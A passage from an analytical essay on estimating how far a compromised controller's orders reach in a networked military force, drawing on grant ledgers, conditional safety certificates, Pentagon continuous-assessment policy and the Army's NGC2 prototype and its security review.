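- every place where a report or request becomes an order without anyone checking it
- every order that a shooter has accepted but not yet carried out, since shooter 1 may act on A's order after moving to B
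- every service that several nodes share, such as a relay, a translator or an update server

The issuer has a record of the grants, but only the shooters know which orders they are still holding. The other two items depend mostly on software settings, and perhaps nobody will think to report those.

An organisation's own documents can supply some of the background. Lanham (2015), in *Rapid Mission Assurance Assessment via Sociotechnical Modeling and Simulation*, wanted leaders to demand more than "simplistic snapshots in time" when they assess the effects of cyberattacks. He used text mining to turn military organisations' documents into network models of their people, roles, tasks, resources and computer systems, then simulated attacks on them. In his simulations, many attacks were only a nuisance to a well-staffed organisation, and only severe or many-sided attacks caused meaningful failure.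 The organisations he modelled processed information and did not fire weapons, so this finding may not carry over to a force that does. Documents also describe what staff intended, so a model built from them would miss reassignments made under jamming.

For the grants themselves, headquarters could either collect reports from the nodes or keep a ledger of everything the issuer has signed.

Reports describe what is actually happening, but if A is compromised, it could leave names out of its list. The shooters would therefore have to report whose orders they accept, and each report is a radio transmission that an enemy might detect.

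A ledger needs no transmissions from the shooters. It can overstate A's reach, because a shooter may have dropped A before the grant expired, but it does not understate A's reach as long as shooters accept only grants that the issuer signed. If the grants in the half-hourly swaps described earlier last 60 minutes and the issuer renews them just before each swap, the ledger would contain unexpired grants to A for shooters 1 to 8 just after the 11:00 swap. A's true reach would be from 4 to 8 shooters, depending on how many release messages had arrived. If all had arrived, the shooters' own reports would show 4.

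The ledger could understate reach in two ways. If B may pass its grants on, the ledger shows that somebody can task shooter 5 under B's grant, but not who. An enemy who stole the issuer's signing key could also create grants that never appear in the ledger. Comparing the ledger with the shooters' reports would expose such a forgery, because a shooter would be obeying a grant that the issuer had no record of signing. Website owners similarly check public logs for security certificates they never requested.

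When the issuer checks A's cap, it recalculates A's reach before signing a new grant, which avoids part of the delay. A map that only recorded changes would show the increase after A had the shooters.

### Certificates with conditions

Safety engineers faced a related problem when machines from different manufacturers began to connect to one another during use. On a farm, for example, a baler can control the speed of the tractor that pulls it. Each manufacturer can test its own machine, but nobody has certified every pairing of tractor and baler that a farmer might make.

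In the early 2010s Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp, of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, proposed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. An engineer writes one for each machine before it goes on sale, listing several guarantees, from strong to weak, and the conditions for each. Some conditions concern the machine it will work with. A baler's certificate, for example, may require a guarantee that the tractor will stop on the baler's command. Other conditions concern the machine's own state, such as whether a sensor is working, and the machine checks these while it runs.

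When the tractor and baler connect, their software compares each machine's conditions with the other's guarantees and selects the strongest guarantee whose conditions all hold. If an old tractor cannot meet the condition for automatic speed control, the baler still works, but the driver controls the speed. Engineers do all the difficult reasoning in advance and the software only does the matching in the field, so the method moves part of the safety argument to run time.

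A certificate for controller A's command reach might look like this, using limits from the previous section:

| Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|
| A can task at most 6 shooters | The issuer counts every unexpired grant against a cap of 6, shooters accept only the issuer's grants, and their clocks are right |
| A can task at most 8 shooters | Every shooter checks its own fixed list of two controllers |
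| A can task at most 12 shooters | No new shooter has joined the force |

Headquarters would use the first row whose conditions hold. If several shooters failed a clock check at 10:40, the guarantee would change from 6 to 8 without a meeting or a new study.

Schneider and Trapp were mainly concerned with accidents, and the method is less reliable against an enemy. A shooter can test its clock against other clocks, but no instrument can confirm that nobody has stolen the issuer's key. A compromised node could also present a genuine certificate and lie about its own state. Some other node therefore needs to be able to check each condition, and a cautious assessor would ignore any row that depends on an untestable one. The second row is safer in this respect because it does not depend on the issuer.

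Certificates also cover only the conditions their writers thought of. If an allied battery arrived without one, headquarters would have to refuse it or fall back on a weaker guarantee. This default is safe, but a mosaic force might have to use it often.

### An hour-old map

Any live map is a little out of date. With the half-hourly swaps, a map drawn at 10:00 and used at 11:00 would compare with the real force as follows:

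| Controller | Shooters on the 10:00 map | Shooters at 11:00 | Names still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0 of 4 |
| B | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 of 4 |
| C | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 4 of 4 |

The map correctly puts A's reach at four shooters, but all four names are wrong. The size is right because the software in this example never gives a controller more than four shooters. No rule keeps particular shooters with A, so the names go out of date at the first swap. A limit on the size of a controller's reach can therefore stay accurate longer than a list of the shooters within it.

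This depends on the rule, not the map. In the earlier jamming example, where no cap applied, A went from 4 shooters to 6 between 10:40 and 10:45, so a map five minutes old gave the wrong size.

Suppose the operators discover at 11:00 that A is hostile. If they use the 10:00 map, they will warn shooters 1 to 4, which now take orders from B, and leave 5 to 8 obeying A. It would be better to tell all 12 shooters to ignore A and cancel any order received from it since 10:00, because the operators can do that without knowing which shooters A controls. The figure of four shooters under A is still useful for deciding how many other weapons to hold ready in case those shooters attack.

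Some decisions require knowing which launchers A could have tampered with. To send technicians to inspect them, the operators need a history of A's grants as well as the current map. By 11:00 A had commanded eight different shooters, and the order to ignore A does not undo any damage already done to the first four.

How often the names are wrong depends on how long the delay is compared with the time between reassignments. If reports take 5 minutes to arrive and shooters are reassigned every 30 minutes, the map is out of date about 17 per cent of the time. If the operators then need 10 minutes to decide, they will act on wrong names about half the time. If shooters were reassigned every 5 minutes, the map would always be at least one round behind. Faster computers would help little, because most of the delay comes from radio links and people.

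Combined reports of different ages can also show an arrangement of forces that never existed. Suppose headquarters has A's list from 10:00 and the lists of B and C from 10:30. Shooters 1 and 2 appear under both A and B, while 5 and 6 appear under nobody. Headquarters can avoid this by timestamping each report and drawing the map for the latest moment that every report covers, here 10:00. The map is then consistent but older.

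### When the network divides

A live map depends on the same radio links as the force it describes. When jamming isolated shooters 10, 11 and 12 and the crew of 10 took command, headquarters could not learn of the change, because only those three nodes had that information and it could not contact them. Its map would still show shooter 10 with a command reach of 0.

Headquarters cannot tell whether the three shooters are destroyed, silent, under shooter 10's command or under an enemy's control. Computer scientists can assemble a consistent picture of a network without stopping it, for example with the method K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published in 1985. But that method assumes that every message eventually arrives. When a network is divided, reports from one side have no route to the other, so neither side can assemble a picture of the whole.

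A sound live estimate would therefore have to widen as nodes fell silent. At 10:45 headquarters knows that A has six shooters and cannot rule out that it also has the three silent ones, so it should set the upper limit of A's reach at 9. If the enemy jammed the remaining shooters too, that limit would rise to 12. The estimate would be least informative during a heavy attack, when commanders would most want to rely on it.

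Headquarters can still tell from its clock when grants expire, without receiving any message. If the issuer last renewed the 30-minute grants at 10:30, they all expire at 11:00 unless a renewal gets through. From then on, headquarters can count the three silent shooters as obeying no controller, and A's maximum falls from 9 back to 6. If headquarters had given shooter 10 any longer authority in advance, that would also be in the issuer's ledger. Both conclusions assume that the shooters' clocks are right and their checks work.

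Each isolated group could also keep a map of its own part of the force and share it when contact returned. The maps would help a later investigation, but they would arrive too late to warn anyone during the separation.

### The Pentagon's move to continuous assessment

The Pentagon has accepted the case against one-time assessments, at least for computer security. In September 2025 it announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its Risk Management Framework, which it said relied too much on static checklists and manual work. The stated aim is to move from "snapshot in time" assessments to automated, continuous ones.

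Under the older framework, officials granted a system an "authority to operate" and often considered the matter settled. Shery Thomas, an information technology officer at Navy Installations Command, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense* that the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval and see cybersecurity as "a continuous state".

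The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. The *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a chart from the DOD's chief information officer, outlines how they would work. Testers try to break into high-risk systems before full use. The organisation that defends the network can then connect a system fully, or partially with isolation, extra sensors and a further review. Once the system is running, dashboards and alerts track its risks, and a watch officer decides whether to disconnect it. The chart also matches the phases to the steps of the old framework, which already included a "monitor" step.

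A blast-radius estimate should also include the power to disconnect. If a watch officer disconnected controller A by mistake, four shooters would stand idle until B or C took them over. An enemy who controlled the watch officer's console could cut off all three controllers and leave all 12 shooters without orders. The console's command reach would still be 0, because no shooter would carry out a task for it.

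Thomas wants systems to react to an anomaly automatically and "lower the temperature" until a person steps in. That would be faster than waiting for an officer, but an enemy could then make a healthy controller look suspicious and trick the force into disconnecting its own commander.

*Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*, from AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, reports that the department first released only a two-page text and a graphic describing the construct. A government shutdown then delayed the implementation plan and the funding. Most of the experts AFCEA interviewed welcomed the idea, but several doubted that it would change much. Michael Smith, of the security company DigiCert, had heard leaders promise an end to checklists and snapshots with each new version. He thought any system of controls tends to produce checklists, because somebody has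 to show that each control is in place. Magdalena LoGrande, of Sigma Defense, thought the old framework already contained the principles but lacked enforcement.

Two of the experts raised points about dependencies. The construct encourages offices to reuse one another's assessments. Smith supported this because it avoids repeated work, but noted that an office would still have to examine how its own system depends on the components someone else had assessed. Chris Usserman, of Infoblox, worried about older equipment that connects to new aircraft and drones. The new policy would apply to a new airframe, but extending it to the airframe's support systems would depend on funding.

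The Pentagon's later statements keep the aim but say little about the construct. In March 2026, Kirsten Davies, the department's CIO, presented her plans to a Senate subcommittee in *Transforming the Department of War's Technology Ecosystem and Cybersecurity Program* (Davies, 2026). She described a "bottom-up review" of the department's risk management, more automated monitoring and changes to the authority-to-operate process, but did not name the construct. She conceded that her office was still focused on compliance "as an output". According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*, President Trump has since given her a second post, and it is unclear whether she will remain CIO. It is hard to tell from these accounts how much of the construct is in use.

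Even a complete version would cover only part of what a live estimate of command reach needs, because the announcement and the chart deal with vulnerabilities, controls and alerts, not with who may task whom. A dashboard could show all three controllers as healthy while the matching software moved every shooter to controller A.

### The Army's Next Generation Command and Control

The closest thing to a public test of these ideas is the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system, NGC2, which gives soldiers and commanders one shared set of data in place of separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace. The US Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) describes four layers: transport, infrastructure, data and applications. In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by the defence company Anduril $99.6 million over 11 months to build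 a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division.

Seven weeks after that announcement, on September 5, Army technology official Gabriele Chiulli wrote an internal memo on the prototype's security. "We cannot control who sees what," he wrote, adding that the Army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* gives the main findings. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to assess. Chiulli concluded that an enemy might gain lasting, undetected access and that the Army should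 treat the system as very high risk.

The missing log matters most for reassessment at run time, because without a record of who did what, nobody can keep a live map of the system or work out afterwards what an intruder reached. An assessor would have to assume that any compromised account had seen everything. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) also quotes the memo's complaint about a seeming "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". Monitoring cannot make up for that if new software arrives faster than anyone adds it to the map.

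The Army and the companies disputed how relevant the memo still was when it became public about four weeks later. Anduril said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development and called the report "an outdated snapshot". Palantir, a data company and Anduril's main partner, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army find and reduce the risks.

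Anduril's reply may well be right, since a seven-week-old prototype changes quickly. But a reassuring assessment of the same system would go out of date just as fast. The replies also include no measurements that would let an outsider check which faults remained. Palantir's statement covers only its own part, while Chiulli was also writing about the combined system and the applications it hosted.

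The Army kept developing the system. In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division used it in an exercise that included cyber and electronic attacks. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) announced in June that Anduril would lead work on a common data layer, with another company, Raft, helping to provide registries of data and services. A registry of services could supply part of a live map by showing what the applications can draw on, but it would not by itself show whose orders a unit would obey.

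In late July about 10,000 soldiers used NGC2 in a simulated battle at Fort Irwin in California. By then it included more than 40 applications from more than 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* describes a different approach to security from the one Chiulli had criticised. Army officials say each application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system, and security teams keep scanning it afterwards. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the division, said that building everything first and taking it apart later to scan it "would take forever".

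In one recent test, monitoring software reassessed an application at run time, detecting unusual behaviour and automatically quarantining the application while investigators looked into it. The case shows that the Army can isolate a program quickly, but not how well its tools tell an attack from a harmless fault, because Axios does not report whether the application was compromised. A false alarm would do little harm if it removed one map program out of 40, but more if it removed a controller, since the controller's shooters would have to wait for another one.

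Some soldiers also temporarily lost access to parts of the system because of connection problems, not as a security measure. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), based on four days at the exercise, adds that equipment lost its connection fairly often and overheated in the desert. Soldiers cooled some antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Scanning and quarantine work only on devices that the monitors can reach, so each lost connection also kept the Army from monitoring part of its own system. Heat and ordinary faults were enough to cause connection problems, without enemy jamming on the scale that mosaic warfare assumes.

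The exercise also provided a small lesson about credentials. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves and riding in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors change it so that soldiers log in once and other checks run in the background. Short-lived grants would also need to be renewed in the background, because soldiers under fire are unlikely to put up with renewing them by hand.

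The list of software will keep changing. U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) announced the end of the prototype stage on July 29 and named the headquarters of I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, as the next to receive the system. The Army intends to keep adding and dropping vendors, and officials told DefenseScoop that some components might not continue. An assessment of the 40 applications at Fort Irwin would therefore not describe the set that I Corps receives.

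NGC2 offers only limited evidence about command reach. Chiulli's memo concerned an early prototype, and its findings on access covered who could read data, not who could give orders to weapons. Read access and command may be connected, since gun crews used the system to fire 26 live howitzer missions at Fort Carson in Colorado, according to Anduril. But an intruder who can read a fire mission cannot necessarily send one, and the memo's published findings do not settle whether an intruder in NGC2 could. The evidence from 2026 comes mostly from officials and reporters the Army invited, and it includes no count of attacks the monitoring missed. A test of command reach would give a hostile account access to the system, record how many crews acted on its orders, and compare that number with what the live map showed at the time.
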